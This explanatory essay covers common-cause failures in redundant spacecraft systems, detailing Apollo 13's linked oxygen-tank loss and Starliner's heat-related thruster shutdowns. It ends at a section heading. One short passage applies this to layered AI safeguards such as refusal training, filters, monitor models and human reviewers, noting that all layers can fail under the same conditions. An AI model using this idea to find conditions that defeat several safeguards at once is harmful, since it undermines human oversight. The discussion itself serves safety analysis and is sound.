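# When Spacecraft Spares Fail Together: Apollo 13, Starliner and Layered AI Safeguards

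## What does a spare protect against?

Redundancy means carrying more units than a function needs, so that the function survives if some of them fail. Crewed spacecraft carry spare computers, tanks, thrusters and parachutes because no replacement part could reach them in time. A spare protects well against a fault that affects only one unit, but badly, and sometimes not at all, against a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables two or more redundant units.

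Spares have failed together on two well-known American spacecraft. In April 1970, one of Apollo 13's two oxygen tanks failed on the way to the Moon, and the tank beside it lost its oxygen too. In June 2024, five thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule went offline as it approached the International Space Station on its first flight with astronauts, most probably because of heat they shared. There is now a similar worry in artificial intelligence (AI), where developers surround a model with several imperfect safeguards and hope that no single cause defeats them all.

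### Two tanks, one fault

Apollo's service module, the uncrewed section behind the astronauts' cabin, carried two oxygen tanks, each with 320 pounds of usable oxygen. The crew breathed some of it, and the fuel cells combined the rest with hydrogen to make the ship's electricity. The basic idea was that the spacecraft could still make an emergency return to Earth after losing one tank, according to Bouman's *Redesign of the Apollo Cryogenic Storage System*, which gives the perspective of North American Rockwell, the company that built the module.

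Fault tolerance is the number of failures a system can suffer and still do its job. The two tanks gave Apollo a fault tolerance of one for getting home. If one tank failed, the ship might still work normally, but its fault tolerance would be zero and the next failure would stop it from getting home. A third tank would raise the fault tolerance to two, if any one of the three were enough. Fault tolerance also depends on the job. Two tanks that give a fault tolerance of one for an emergency return may give none for finishing the mission as planned.

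NASA (2023) requires crewed spacecraft to tolerate at least one failure wherever the result could be catastrophic, such as the death or permanent disability of a crew member. Some parts, such as the main structure and the walls of pressure vessels, are exempt because a spacecraft cannot carry a second hull. For these, engineers rely on approved standards and safety margins. Emergency equipment does not count towards fault tolerance, because it may not be enough to control the emergency. A fire, for example, can outgrow a fire extinguisher.

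The Starliner investigation that NASA released in February 2026 uses these counts. According to SpaceQ (2026), a space news site, the propulsion system lacked the two-fault tolerance that NASA required for the burn that takes the capsule out of orbit. The flaw dated from early in the design, but nobody identified it until preparations for the 2024 launch. As the capsule returned without its astronauts, a thruster in the crew module failed, leaving zero fault tolerance. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports the investigators' judgment that losing the one remaining thruster for that control axis would have meant the loss of a crew.

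### The multiplication

The appeal of a spare is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose each tank fails once in 100 missions. The chance of losing both is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails on a mission where the first already has. If the failures are independent, meaning that the loss of one unit does not change the chance of losing another, the second factor is still 1 in 100:

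1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

If a third tank is just as reliable and fails independently of the other two, the chance of losing all three falls to one in a million. Few other improvements reduce the risk as much for the effort involved. To make a single tank a hundred times more reliable, a manufacturer would have to find and remove almost every way it can fail, then run tens of thousands of trials to prove the result. A second tank costs money and adds weight and some complexity, and at some point the added complexity begins to reduce safety.

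No crewed spacecraft has flown 10,000 missions, so nobody has observed the 1 in 10,000 rate. It comes from multiplying the two tanks' failure rates, which is valid only if the tanks fail independently. If losing the first tank raises the second's chance of failing from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the crew loses both tanks once in 1,000 missions, ten times as often as the designers believed. Testing each tank by itself would not reveal this, because each would still fail once in 100.

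NASA's *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024), a guide to the computers and electronics of crewed craft, states that redundancy is "only effective if redundant components can be shown to fail independently". Designers who follow the guide divide a system into fault containment regions. A single fault can reach every part in a region because the parts share hardware, such as a power line, so the designer counts any number of failures inside one region as one failure. A critical function needs units in at least two regions to survive one fault, and in at least three to survive two. By the same rule, two oxygen tanks that one explosion can empty count as one tank.

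The simple multiplication also assumes that the spare takes over when the crew needs it. A tank plumbed into the same supply line does this more or less automatically, but a backup computer has to detect that the main one has failed, and it will sometimes miss the failure. In NASA's comparison of two models of a main computer with one backup, reliability over one year is 62% higher if the backup catches every failure than if it misses some. Engineers typically assume that a computer's built-in self-tests catch fewer than half of its faults. So even when two units fail independently, the spare can add much less reliability than the multiplication implies.

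### Three routes to joint failure

According to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in *Nuclear Safety*, the term "common-cause failure" has no standard definition, although such failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that rely on redundancy. The IAEA, the international nuclear energy agency, defines it as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. On a strict reading, a tank that bursts and wrecks its neighbour is a doubtful case, because the first tank failed from something inside it and the second from the blast. The broader sense, the loss of two or more redundant units through one cause, includes this case.

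A single cause can affect several units in three ways, each calling for different precautions. A family that keeps two cars so that somebody can always get to work could experience all three.

On an exceptionally cold night, both cars' batteries go flat. The cold is a common stress, a condition that acts on several units at once. Neither car damaged the other, and both may be in good condition. If every breakdown happened this way, the family would be stranded as often with two cars as with one. In a spacecraft, the stress may be heat, vibration, a burst of radiation from the Sun, or a surge on a power line that feeds several units. It can also come from the work itself, because units that share a job tend to be busy at the same time.

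Another time, a wiring fault sets one car alight in the garage and the fire spreads to the other. This is a propagating failure, in which one unit fails and damages the next. A spare can then increase the risk of losing everything, because either car could start the fire. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of catching fire on its own, and either fire always destroyed both, the family would lose both cars with a chance of 1 − (99/100 × 99/100), or about 1 in 50, which is about twice the risk of losing a single car. Real cases are milder, since many failures don't damage anything nearby and many units are too far apart for damage to spread, but this added risk is why engineers care so much about where a spare goes.

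Or suppose the two cars are the same model, with the same mistake in the software that starts the engine. When conditions trigger the mistake, neither car starts, even if they are in different cities. A shared design fault is present in every copy of a unit, wherever the copies are, and can go unnoticed for years. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, counts a component towards a common-cause failure even if it has not yet failed, provided it has a deficiency that would have made it fail when needed.

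Spacecraft often run the same program on several computers and compare the outputs, so that a computer with a damaged chip stands out. But if every copy meets the same unexpected condition at the same moment, such as a division by zero, all the computers go wrong in the same way and comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error. NASA's *HR-31*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, calls this the "most insidious" way for such software to fail.

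Engineers can guard against a flaw in a shared design by giving the backup a different design, which they call dissimilar redundancy. The Russian Soyuz capsule, for example, has a separate ballistic mode of re-entry in case it loses its main attitude control. But dissimilar backups can still fail together if they share a location. NASA gives the example of dissimilar backups whose power all runs through one conduit, so that they all lose power if the conduit is severed.

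Accidents tend to combine the routes. Apollo 13 was mainly a propagating failure. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* attributed the loss of pressure in tank 1 to the failure of tank 2, and the investigators found no evidence that any outside force had acted on tank 2 in flight. They also concluded that the accident did not result from "a chance malfunction in a statistical sense", the only kind of failure that the simple multiplication covers.

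Starliner's thruster problems came mainly from a common stress. SpaceQ lists the investigation's most probable direct causes as oxidizer partly vaporizing on its way to the thrusters, a Teflon part deforming inside the oxidizer valves, and the mechanical demand of the firing commands. Heat probably links these causes, although NASA was still working on the technical root cause when it released the findings. The valve part suggests that a design weakness also played some role.

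Both failures arose through a shared environment, meaning the surroundings that redundant units have in common, such as a compartment, its heat or its moisture. Bouman described Apollo's two oxygen systems as "completely independent in operation". Their plumbing was nearly independent, because the pipes met only downstream of check valves, which stopped oxygen from flowing from one tank into the other. But the two tanks stood on the same shelf in the same bay, according to NASA's history of the accident. Starliner's thrusters sat close together in housings on the service module, where several could get hot at once.

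### Layered safeguards in AI

AI safeguards are spares in a looser sense. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or catch harmful behaviour by an AI system, such as training that leads a model to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on its inputs or outputs, a second model that monitors the first, or a human reviewer. Each misses some cases, so developers use several in the hope that they won't all miss the same ones. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss this strategy under its usual name, defence in depth. They use an image from accident research in which the layers are slices of Swiss cheese and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Their calculation is the same as the one for two tanks, but with more layers. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion,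 which is far safer than a single technique that fails once in a hundred. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together one time in ten, and the single technique is safer. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work devoted to which AI safety techniques fail under the same conditions.

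## How did losing one oxygen tank on Apollo 13 cost the other?

Apollo 13 left Florida on 11 April 1970 carrying James Lovell, John Swigert and Fred Haise. It had two oxygen tanks, either of which should have been enough to get them home. Almost 56 hours into the flight, a fire inside tank 2 broke it open. Within about three seconds tank 1 was losing oxygen too, and about two hours later its pressure was too low to run the ship's last working fuel cell. Investigators found no sign of a fault inside tank 1, which leaked because it stood beside tank 2.

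### What the tanks shared

The service module was a cylinder with six bays around a central tunnel, and bay 4 held most of the equipment that made the ship's electricity. *Report of Design Panel* (Himmel, Brown, Lindley and colleagues, 1970) describes three shelves in that bay. The three fuel cells were on the upper shelf, both oxygen tanks and their valves were on the shelf below, and the hydrogen tanks were at the bottom.

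Bouman calls the two oxygen systems "completely independent in operation", which is fairly accurate for the flow of oxygen. Each tank had its own heaters, fans, gauges and supply line, and check valves kept oxygen from flowing between them. A leak in one tank would therefore not drain the other, and the design allowed for an emergency return on the remaining tank. But the systems were still linked in operation through their electric heaters, which kept up the pressure in each tank as the crew drew oxygen from it. In automatic mode, Himmel and colleagues note, the heaters came on only when the pressure in both tanks was low.

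The two oxygen systems were physically close together. One block of valves on the shelf contained the relief valves, pressure gauges and pressure switches for both tanks. A second block joined the two supply lines and then divided the oxygen among the fuel cells. Fire, debris or a sudden rise in pressure could reach both tanks, both sets of pipes and all three fuel cells. The fuel cells were also less redundant than their number suggests. The ship could manage for a while on one, but all three needed oxygen from the same two tanks.

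Each tank was a double-walled metal sphere. The oxygen inside was very cold and at around 900 pounds per square inch (psi), some 60 times the air pressure at sea level, which made it a dense fluid, neither ordinary liquid nor ordinary gas. Two small electric fans stirred it, because otherwise it settled into layers of different density and the quantity gauge became less accurate. The fans' wires ran through the oxygen and were insulated with Teflon, which resists fire in ordinary air but burns in oxygen at this pressure. All the wiring entered through a narrow metal conduit at the top of the tank.

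### From the fans to the bang

The first odd reading came 46 hours and 40 minutes after launch, when the crew switched on the fans and the oxygen quantity gauge for tank 2 jumped to over 100%. The gauge had probably short-circuited, but its circuit carried far too little energy to start a fire, and the crew ran the fans twice more without trouble.

At 55:52:58 Mission Control asked for another stir, and at 55:53:20 the fans in tank 2 came on. Less than three seconds later the current from one fuel cell surged by 11 amps and one of the fans stopped. The fan wiring had short-circuited, and an electric arc set its Teflon insulation alight. The insulation had almost certainly been damaged two weeks before launch, when the tank's heater switches failed during a ground operation. NASA's *Report of Apollo 13 Review Board* (1970) puts the energy of the arc at 10 to 20 joules, roughly what it takes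 to lift a bag of sugar a metre or two. In a parallel inquiry, published as NASA's *Spacecraft Incident Investigation* (1970), engineers at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston calculated that the arc could have released as much as 160 joules, and found in tests that about a hundredth of that was enough to ignite the insulation.

The fire spread slowly. Pressure in tank 2 began to rise 13 seconds after the first short circuit, and within another five seconds more shorts had stopped the second fan. By 55:54:00 the pressure had risen from 887 to 954 psi. It then held steady for about 15 seconds, perhaps because the burning slowed as it moved from one piece of Teflon to the next, before climbing to a peak of 1,008 psi at 55:54:45. The relief valve was open at that point, as designed, and the pressure fell to 996 psi over the next eight seconds.

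The pressure in tank 2 peaked at 1,008 psi, less than half the pressure at which tanks of this design had burst in tests, so pressure alone did not burst the tank. Both investigations concluded that the fire had most probably followed the wires to the conduit, the one place where burning insulation came close to the tank wall, and weakened the metal there. When engineers burned insulation inside a similar conduit, the conduit failed within seconds.

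High-pressure oxygen then rushed into the space between the tank's two walls, broke a safety disc and poured into bay 4. It may also have set fire to the plastic film that lined the bay, which would have added to the pressure. The bay's outer panel, an inch-thick sheet of aluminium honeycomb bolted along every edge, blew off. It probably struck the ship's main antenna, because the signal to Earth vanished for 1.8 seconds at 55:54:53. The crew heard a loud bang, and at 55:55:20 they reported, "I believe we've had a problem here."

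A slower leak might have done more damage by pushing the command module, which was the crew's cabin, loose from the service module before blowing off the bay's panel. The Apollo 13 Review Board estimated that an even pressure of about 25 psi in the bay would remove the panel. The joints between the two modules would have given way at an average of only about 10 psi against the cabin's heat shield. Open passages connected the bays, so oxygen from a slower leak would have had time to spread through the whole service module.

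### The leak in tank 1

When the signal returned, the readings for tank 2 were off the ends of their scales. The pressure in tank 1 had dropped from 879 to 782 psi in less than three seconds. It then fell more slowly, taking about 130 minutes to become too low to supply a fuel cell.

NASA's engineers in Houston calculated from the rate of the fall that the oxygen was escaping through an opening of about 0.005 square inches, the area of a round hole 2 millimetres wide. A completely severed supply line would have emptied the tank faster. The source could have been a partly broken line, a relief valve or check valve that no longer sealed, or the thin tube leading to the pressure switch, which was about the right size. Tank 1's fans, heaters and gauges all still worked, so the tank itself may have been intact, with only a pipe or valve damaged.

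Neither the Houston engineers nor the Review Board established how the leak started. The engineers left two possibilities open. The shock of the panel tearing away may have cracked a line or jarred a valve, or the failure of tank 2 may have caused the damage directly.

At 55:54:53.323, just before the signal was lost, tank 1's pressure dropped by 4 psi. In the Houston reconstruction, the rapid pressure rise that blew off the panel began about two-tenths of a second later. If the drop was the start of tank 1's leak, tank 2 had damaged tank 1 before the panel moved. But the evidence is weak, because 4 psi was the smallest change the telemetry could register and a trivial variation might have produced it.

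The condition of tank 2 would also help decide the matter, because a tank that stayed in one piece would have thrown off few fragments. The crew photographed the service module after releasing it, shortly before re-entry. Specialists who enhanced the pictures for the Houston inquiry believed at least part of tank 2 was still in place, but the Apollo 13 Review Board held that the photographs did not establish its condition.

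A shield between the tanks might have stopped a jet of hot oxygen, but it would have done little against a shock travelling through the shelf and the module's frame. The shock closed five valves in the system that fed the small steering thrusters. Together, those valves served all four groups of thrusters, which were spaced around the outside of the module. Heat also reached the next bay, where a sensor on a propellant tank in bay 3 warmed by about 4°F in 20 seconds. NASA's engineers took this as confirmation that part of the beam between the bays had failed. Moving tank 1 one bay along would therefore have helped, but perhaps not enough.

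### Lost power and missing warnings

Tank 1 still held oxygen, but two of the three fuel cells were no longer receiving any, because the shock had shut the valves on the oxygen lines to cells 1 and 3. In tests, a jolt of more than 86 times the force of gravity, lasting 11 thousandths of a second, was enough to close a valve of this type. The two cells ran for almost three minutes on the oxygen left in the pipes and then failed, at about 55:58. This cut the ship's main power supply by two-thirds well before the leak in tank 1 could have.

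Each fuel cell had a valve indicator, but it showed "closed" only if the oxygen valve and the hydrogen valve had both shut. The hydrogen valves had stayed open, so the indicators gave no warning. Bouman explains that this wiring suited work on the ground, where technicians had to make sure that the two valves were either both open or both closed. Closing only one puts a damaging pressure difference across the cell. According to the Apollo 13 Review Board, a crew that knew about the closed valves could have reopened them before the cells ran out of oxygen. The cells would still have failed once tank 1 was empty, but the crew would have avoided a power failure while they were trying to work out what had happened.

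The pressure alarm for tank 2 should have sounded at 55:54:29, about 24 seconds before the bang, when the reading passed 975 psi. It did not, because the oxygen and hydrogen tanks shared one alarm circuit, and a low reading from a hydrogen tank had already triggered it two minutes earlier. While that reading stayed low, no other reading on the circuit could set off the alarm. Ordinary dips in hydrogen pressure had triggered the alarm several times during the flight, because the hydrogen threshold was only 1 psi below the pressure at which the heaters normally came on. The warnings, like the tanks, could therefore fail together because of one minor event.

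Mission Control had a backup of sorts, a light that should have come on about 30 seconds before tank 2 failed. If it did, nobody noticed. The Review Board concluded that no one could have saved the tank in the time available, though either warning would have helped with the diagnosis.

The flight controllers at first suspected their instruments. Tank 2's quantity gauge had been faulty for nine hours, a nitrogen reading from fuel cell 1 was inconsistent with the cell's other pressures, and the electrical supply looked normal just after the bang. When two fuel cells stopped supplying power, the controllers turned to the electrical system, because the cells might only have been disconnected. The failure of fuel cell 3 had also cut power to tank 2's temperature and quantity gauges. The controllers realized that tank 2 was lost only after the crew restored power to those gauges.

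Fuel cell 2 was now carrying the whole load and its voltage was sagging. The crew supported it with one of the batteries needed for re-entry while they switched off equipment, which used about half the battery's charge. Mission Control tried to raise the pressure in tank 1 with the tank's heaters and fans, then had the crew close the valves to the two failed fuel cells in case the oxygen was escaping beyond the valves. Neither measure worked. About an hour and a half after the accident, it was clear that nothing would stop the leak.

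### Why the lunar module survived

The crew got home in the lunar module, which was meant to land two of them on the Moon. It was docked to the nose of the command module, with the crew's cabin between it and the service module. It had its own oxygen, water, batteries, guidance system and engines. The service module could supply it with a little electricity while they were docked, but the lunar module did not depend on that, so it still had everything it needed after the explosion in bay 4.

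NASA's *Apollo 13 Mission Report* (1970) describes how the crew used the lunar module's engine to get home. Before the tank failed, the ship had left the free-return path, which would have taken it around the Moon and back to Earth without another engine burn. On its new course it would have come back near Earth but gone into orbit instead of landing. The service module's main engine might have corrected this, but it needed a lot of electricity and nobody knew what state the module was in. Mission Control instead chose the lunar module's descent engine, which Apollo 9's crew had already tested with the two craft docked. A burn 61 hours and 30 minutes into the flight put the ship back on a path to Earth. A longer burn at 79:28, after the ship had passed behind the Moon, shortened the trip by about nine hours and moved the landing from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific, where the main recovery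 ships were waiting.

Supplies were a closer matter. The lunar module's makers had built it to keep two men alive for two days, and it now had to keep three alive for about three and a half. The crew cut its use of electricity to around a fifth of the normal rate. This also saved water, which cooled the electronics. When they released the lunar module at 141:30, about an hour before re-entry, it had the following left, by the Apollo 13 Review Board's estimate:

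| Supply | Time remaining |
|---|---|
| Electrical power | 4½ hours |
| Cooling water | 5½ hours |
| Oxygen | 124 hours |

The lunar module easily replaced the lost tanks as a source of oxygen, but it had only a few hours of power to spare, about half the time saved by the faster route home. The true margin was somewhat wider than the table indicates, because Mission Control let the crew use supplies more freely towards the end and because the lunar module's batteries also recharged the command module's. Controllers devised a way to do this by sending current backwards through a cable that normally carried power from the command module to the lunar module.

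Carbon dioxide was a harder limit. Lithium hydroxide canisters removed it from the air, and NASA calculated that the crew needed 85 hours' worth. The lunar module had enough for 53 hours. The command module had enough for 182, but its canisters did not fit the lunar module's system. Engineers in Houston designed an adapter that the crew could make from materials on board. By the time the crew had built it, 93 hours into the flight, the carbon dioxide had reached the highest level that the mission rules allowed. It then fell to about a seventieth of that level. Keeping the two craft's systems separate had protected the lunar module from the accident, but it also meant that their supplies were not interchangeable.

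The lunar module also had a fault of its own. At 97:13:53 Haise heard a thump and saw particles venting from the area around two of its four descent batteries. The current from each battery had jumped from 3 amps or less to more than 30. The possible short circuit cleared within seconds, and ten minutes later the batteries were sharing the load evenly again. The Apollo 13 Review Board found no direct link with the accident but called the anomaly a potentially serious electrical problem, and engineers were still investigating it when the board reported. The lunar module's batteries were independent of bay 4, but that did not make them any less likely to fail, and by then the crew had no other source of power for the journey.

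Timing mattered too. The accident happened on the way to the Moon, while the lunar module was still full. After a landing, the crew would have left its lower half on the surface, with the descent engine and four of its six main batteries. Haise and Lovell had just been inspecting the craft, so the controllers who specialized in it were on duty. At most other times on the outward journey, assembling a full team would have taken at least half an hour. None of the three checklists for starting the lunar module suited the emergency, so Mission Control had to adapt one on the spot. The crew and controllers didn't begin starting the lunar module until about 15 minutes before the service module's oxygen ran out, and the shortened checklist got it running in under an hour.

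### What changed for Apollo 14

NASA's first concern was the fire. Bouman lists the new rules for the oxygen system: as little combustible material as possible, no moving parts in the oxygen, fewer components that workers had to install without seeing them, and clearer instruments. The redesigned tanks had no fans and used three heaters instead of two. They also had a new sensor close to the hottest part of the heater, because the old one had not shown the highest temperatures in the tank.

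The engineers also found the same hazard elsewhere in bay 4, in the valves that fed oxygen to the fuel cells. Like the tanks, these valves contained Teflon-coated wiring in high-pressure oxygen, so NASA replaced them with a type that shielded the electrical parts. The new indicators showed "closed" and triggered an alarm if either valve shut. NASA also lowered the threshold for the hydrogen warning, which made it less likely to go off for no reason and mask another warning.

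In July 1970 NASA decided to add a third oxygen tank. It went into sector 1, which had been empty on Apollo 13 and lay on the opposite side of the service module from bay 4. This was the change that dealt most directly with the shared bay, but Bouman gives three reasons for it, and only one concerns the loss of both original tanks:

- It gave more confidence that the mission would succeed with tanks of a new design.
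- It provided oxygen for the return if the crew could not draw any from tanks 1 and 2.
- Nobody yet understood how the system would perform at low oxygen density without fans to stir it.

Later Apollo missions were going to need a third tank anyway, because they would stay longer and include more work outside the spacecraft. Apollo 14 gave NASA a chance to try the arrangement early.

The pipes of the new tank, tank 3, ran in parallel with those of tank 2, so distance alone did not isolate it. NASA therefore added a valve so the crew could cut tank 3 off from the rest of the system and keep its oxygen for the command module. The valve drew power from a battery circuit, so it would still work if the fuel cells failed. Once isolated, tank 3 would give the crew oxygen to breathe but none for making electricity, so NASA also installed a 400-ampere-hour auxiliary battery in the service module.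 Together, the tank and battery could replace some of what the lunar module had provided on Apollo 13, though not its engine.

These additions protected better against damage spreading from bay 4 than against a shared design fault. Tank 3 had the same new design as the other two. The isolation valve had the same part number as the new fuel cell valves, and the battery was identical to the lunar module's descent batteries.

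Apollo 14's crew tested the system in flight in early 1971. NASA's *Command and Service Module Performance*, a chapter of the mission's report, records that the oxygen supply met the demands expected of later flights, even when the oxygen in a tank was at less than 20% of its full density. This partly answered Bouman's third point.

One of the barriers between the tanks, the check valve for tank 2, leaked in flight. Before launch, technicians had found the original valve stuck open and replaced it with a different type, which let gas leak from tank 3 into tank 2. The valve's main purpose was to seal tank 2 off from the rest of the system if that tank failed, and the replacement had qualified for this at a pressure difference of 60 psi, far more than it met in normal flight. The leak appeared at small pressure differences, when both tanks were working. After further tests, NASA concluded that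 the leak would do no harm in normal or abnormal operation.

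## Why did five Starliner thrusters fail during one approach?

On 6 June 2024, a day after launch, Starliner was approaching the International Space Station when its computers switched off five of its small thrusters. For a time, astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams could not fly the capsule forwards. Mission Control got four working again, and Starliner docked. The main cause was probably heat the thrusters shared, rather than damage spreading from one to the next as on Apollo 13.

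### Thrusters in doghouses

Starliner has a crew module, which lands under parachutes, and behind it a service module, which burns up in the atmosphere. The service module carries 28 small thrusters, called the reaction control system, which turn the capsule and nudge it in any direction. They sit in four housings around the outside, which engineers call doghouses. Each doghouse holds seven of the small thrusters and five larger engines, which have more than ten times the thrust and make bigger changes in speed.

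Starliner has several thrusters for each direction of movement. Eight of the 28, for example, point backwards to push the capsule forwards, so it can lose some of them and still reach the station. The thrusters are also divided among four doghouses, so a leak or fire in one would probably spare the others. But all four doghouses have the same design, and thrusters in several of them may fire repeatedly during a busy approach. Separate housings give little protection against heat that builds up in all of them at the same time.

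### The approach to the station

A spacecraft can move along three lines (forwards and back, left and right, up and down) and turn in three ways (roll, pitch and yaw). Engineers call these the six degrees of freedom, and a pilot needs control over all of them to dock safely.

Two backward-pointing thrusters failed first. According to R&D World, a trade magazine, flight rules called for the crew to abandon the approach at that point. NASA waived the rules and two more thrusters then failed, according to Jalopnik's *Astronauts Lost Control Of Boeing Starliner While Docking With International Space Station*, which quotes Wilmore: "We lost the fourth thruster. Now we've lost 6DOF control." R&D World says that after the first two failures, the capsule was one failure away from losing this control, which covers all six degrees of freedom. By Wilmore's count, it could still lose one more thruster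 at that point and keep 6DOF control. A fifth thruster also went offline during the approach.

According to NASA's investigation report, quoted in The Space Review, Starliner kept some control but could no longer move forwards and had weaker control of pitch and yaw. It could not dock without forward motion. The investigators concluded that backing away to try again or returning straight to Earth could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew at greater risk. Either choice would have required more use of thrusters that were already malfunctioning.

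Mission Control fired the disabled thrusters one at a time and recovered four of the five. SpaceNews reported that Starliner docked at 1:34 p.m. Eastern time, more than an hour late and nearly 27 hours after launch. The investigators found that Wilmore's manual piloting during part of the approach had not specifically contributed to the shutdowns, according to SpaceQ. In 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the loss of manoeuvrability and the financial damage.

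### From heat to shutdown

Bad luck is a poor explanation for five thruster failures in one approach. If each of the 28 thrusters had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing on the way to the station, the chance of losing five or more would be about 1 in 120,000. The 1 in 100 figure is only an illustration, and five failures would be less surprising if the thrusters were less reliable. But five would be the average result only if each thruster had about an 18% chance of failing, and thrusters that unreliable would have kept failing at random. Instead, the ones that engineers test-fired after docking worked almost normally.

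A thruster takes in heat from sunlight, from its own repeated firing, which soaks back into it, and from the larger engines beside it, according to New Space Economy, an industry website that summarized the investigation report. With no air to carry this heat away, it has to radiate into space or spread through the surrounding metal, and in a crowded doghouse some of that metal is part of other hot engines.

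The trouble probably began in the oxidizer supply. Each thruster burns a fuel, monomethylhydrazine, with an oxidizer, nitrogen tetroxide. The two ignite on contact, so the thruster can fire in very short pulses. Nitrogen tetroxide boils at about 21°C at sea-level pressure, but the much higher pressure in the supply lines keeps it liquid above that temperature. The pressure drops as the liquid speeds through a narrow valve, and if the liquid is hot enough, some of it turns to vapour. Vapour takes up far more room than liquid, so less oxidizer gets through the valve with each pulse.

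The passage through the valve may also have narrowed. The valve contains a poppet, a moving part with Teflon seals that lifts to let the oxidizer through. In *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, an article for the website Space Scout, Emily B (2026) explains that the seals can "extrude", or swell and move outwards into the path of the flow. She attributes this to a manufacturing and design defect that left the seals not fully held in place, and says heat made it worse. Repeated firing probably contributed too, because every pulse works the valve again.

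These two problems can make each other worse. A swollen seal leaves a smaller gap, so the pressure drops more steeply across it and more of the oxidizer boils. A thruster that is only slightly too hot may therefore still lose a good deal of thrust from the two problems combined.

With less oxidizer, the pressure in the combustion chamber falls. Starliner's computers monitor that pressure and stop using a thruster if the reading goes outside a set limit. Emily B stresses that the software disqualified the five thrusters, which had not physically failed in the usual sense. Such a limit is useful because, according to New Space Economy, unburned propellant can build up in a weak thruster and detonate.

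The software rule suits a fault in one thruster, when the others can easily take over, but it is less suitable when many weaken together, because it turns a partial loss of thrust into a complete one and can do so several times within a short period. All the thrusters had the same kind of limit, which was another thing they had in common. Raising the limit would have kept more thrusters available, but at some risk of an explosion inside a doghouse.

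The shutdowns may also have added to the heat. When a thruster shuts down, the others have to fire more to give the capsule the same push. If eight thrusters share the work equally and two shut down, each of the remaining six must do a third more (8/6 ≈ 1.33). In practice the computers divide the work unequally, depending on which way the capsule has to move or turn. But extra firing produces extra heat, so each shutdown could have made the next more likely.

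If demand shifted from failed thrusters to working ones, the accident was partly a propagating failure, but there is little evidence of this. The investigation's probable causes, as SpaceQ quotes them, do not include such a shift. The sequence of shutdowns is also weak evidence, because the thrusters would cross the limit one after another even if no shutdown affected how the others heated up.

One of the five thrusters never recovered. New Space Economy reports that its valve seemed to open in a later test firing, but the chamber pressure stayed below a tenth of normal and the expected heat from combustion did not appear. This suggests that the oxidizer was almost completely blocked. A more severe form of the swelling is a likely cause, though the investigators also considered debris and a broken poppet. In this case the software was right to stop using the thruster.

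### Testing in orbit and on the ground

NASA and Boeing spent the summer of 2024 trying to find out whether the thrusters were reliable enough for the journey home. With Starliner docked, engineers fired seven of them for about 1.2 seconds each and measured how hard each one pushed the station. All seven gave normal readings, according to Inverse's *A Weird Final Test for Boeing's Starliner Uncovered the Likely Cause*. The Space Review reported in August that after another round of firings, thrust was close to normal across the whole vehicle. One thruster had recovered from 80% of its rated thrust to 98%.

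This was good news, and it fitted the heat explanation well, since vapour turns back into liquid when a supply line cools. But engineers could not tell from it how soon the trouble would return, because a thruster that has cooled for days and fires for about a second is in a very different state from one that has been pulsing for hours beside other hot engines.

The team tested a thruster built for a future Starliner at NASA's White Sands Test Facility in New Mexico. They fired it much as the flight thrusters had fired on the way to the station, then simulated return trips. Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024) describes five such trips, from undocking to the deorbit burn, with 500 pulses. The team then used longer and more frequent pulses to get closer to the temperatures in flight, and reproduced the loss of thrust.

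Engineers examined the thruster and found that the Teflon had extruded. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, called this "a bit of a surprise" and said it increased the level of discomfort. It was more worrying than a temporary vapour problem because a part that changes shape may recover when it cools or may be worse the next time it gets hot, and nobody could open the valves in orbit to check.

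The ground tests are the best physical evidence for the explanation because they show that heavy use can both deform the seals and reduce thrust. They don't show how much each problem contributed to each shutdown in flight. Examining the flight thrusters might have settled this, but they burned up with the service module. NASA also blacked out many details of the technical causes in the report it released in February 2026, some of them at Boeing's direction, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. The software certainly shut the thrusters down, but the investigators describe oxidizer vapour and swollen seals as only the most probable causes.

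### Why the capsule came home empty

To leave orbit, Starliner slows down by firing its larger engines while its small thrusters keep it pointing the right way. The engines and thrusters share the doghouses, so the crew would depend on the small thrusters just as the larger engines were adding heat.

NASA needed a limit, such as an amount of firing that the thrusters could certainly withstand, but did not have one. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* reports that after weeks of tests and modelling, engineers still could not determine how much use would cause the thrusters to lose performance. Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, said, "we just don't know how much we can use the thrusters".

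The number of working thrusters could not make up for this. A capsule with 27 of its 28 thrusters working would have a comfortable reserve if they failed independently, but if the same heat could weaken many of them, that reserve might disappear within one burn. Engineers could not say how likely that was. The capsule might well have been safe, and Boeing had declared its confidence in it on 2 August, but nobody could put a reliable upper limit on the danger.

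On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew and return Wilmore and Williams in SpaceX's Dragon capsule. This was dissimilar redundancy at the scale of a whole spacecraft. It worked because Dragon has its own design and thrusters, which Starliner's heat problem did not affect. But NASA had to remove two other astronauts from the next Dragon flight to free up seats, and Wilmore and Williams spent 286 days in space on a test flight planned for about ten.

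Accounts of how NASA reached the decision differ. Stich said at the time that it was unanimous and that the discussions had been tense but not heated. The 2026 report, which drew on 66 interviews, includes recollections of yelling in meetings. Some interviewees also felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The burden of proof matters a great deal when the evidence is inconclusive, and it is hard to prove thrusters either safe or dangerous when they work in short tests but lose thrust in a harsher one.

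Starliner undocked on 6 September and moved away quickly, in a simpler departure than earlier plans called for. NASA had disabled the software that would have switched off weak thrusters. Two thrusters in the service module became hotter than expected during the deorbit burn but kept working, and the capsule landed at White Sands shortly after midnight Eastern time. Stich did not immediately know whether the software would have shut those two down.

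Stich said that Wilmore and Williams would have landed safely aboard Starliner, but that leaving them on the station had still been right. The safe landing is weak evidence of how large the risk was. Even if the chance of disaster had been 1 in 20, which is far too high for a crew, 19 out of 20 landings would have been safe.

### Three other weaknesses

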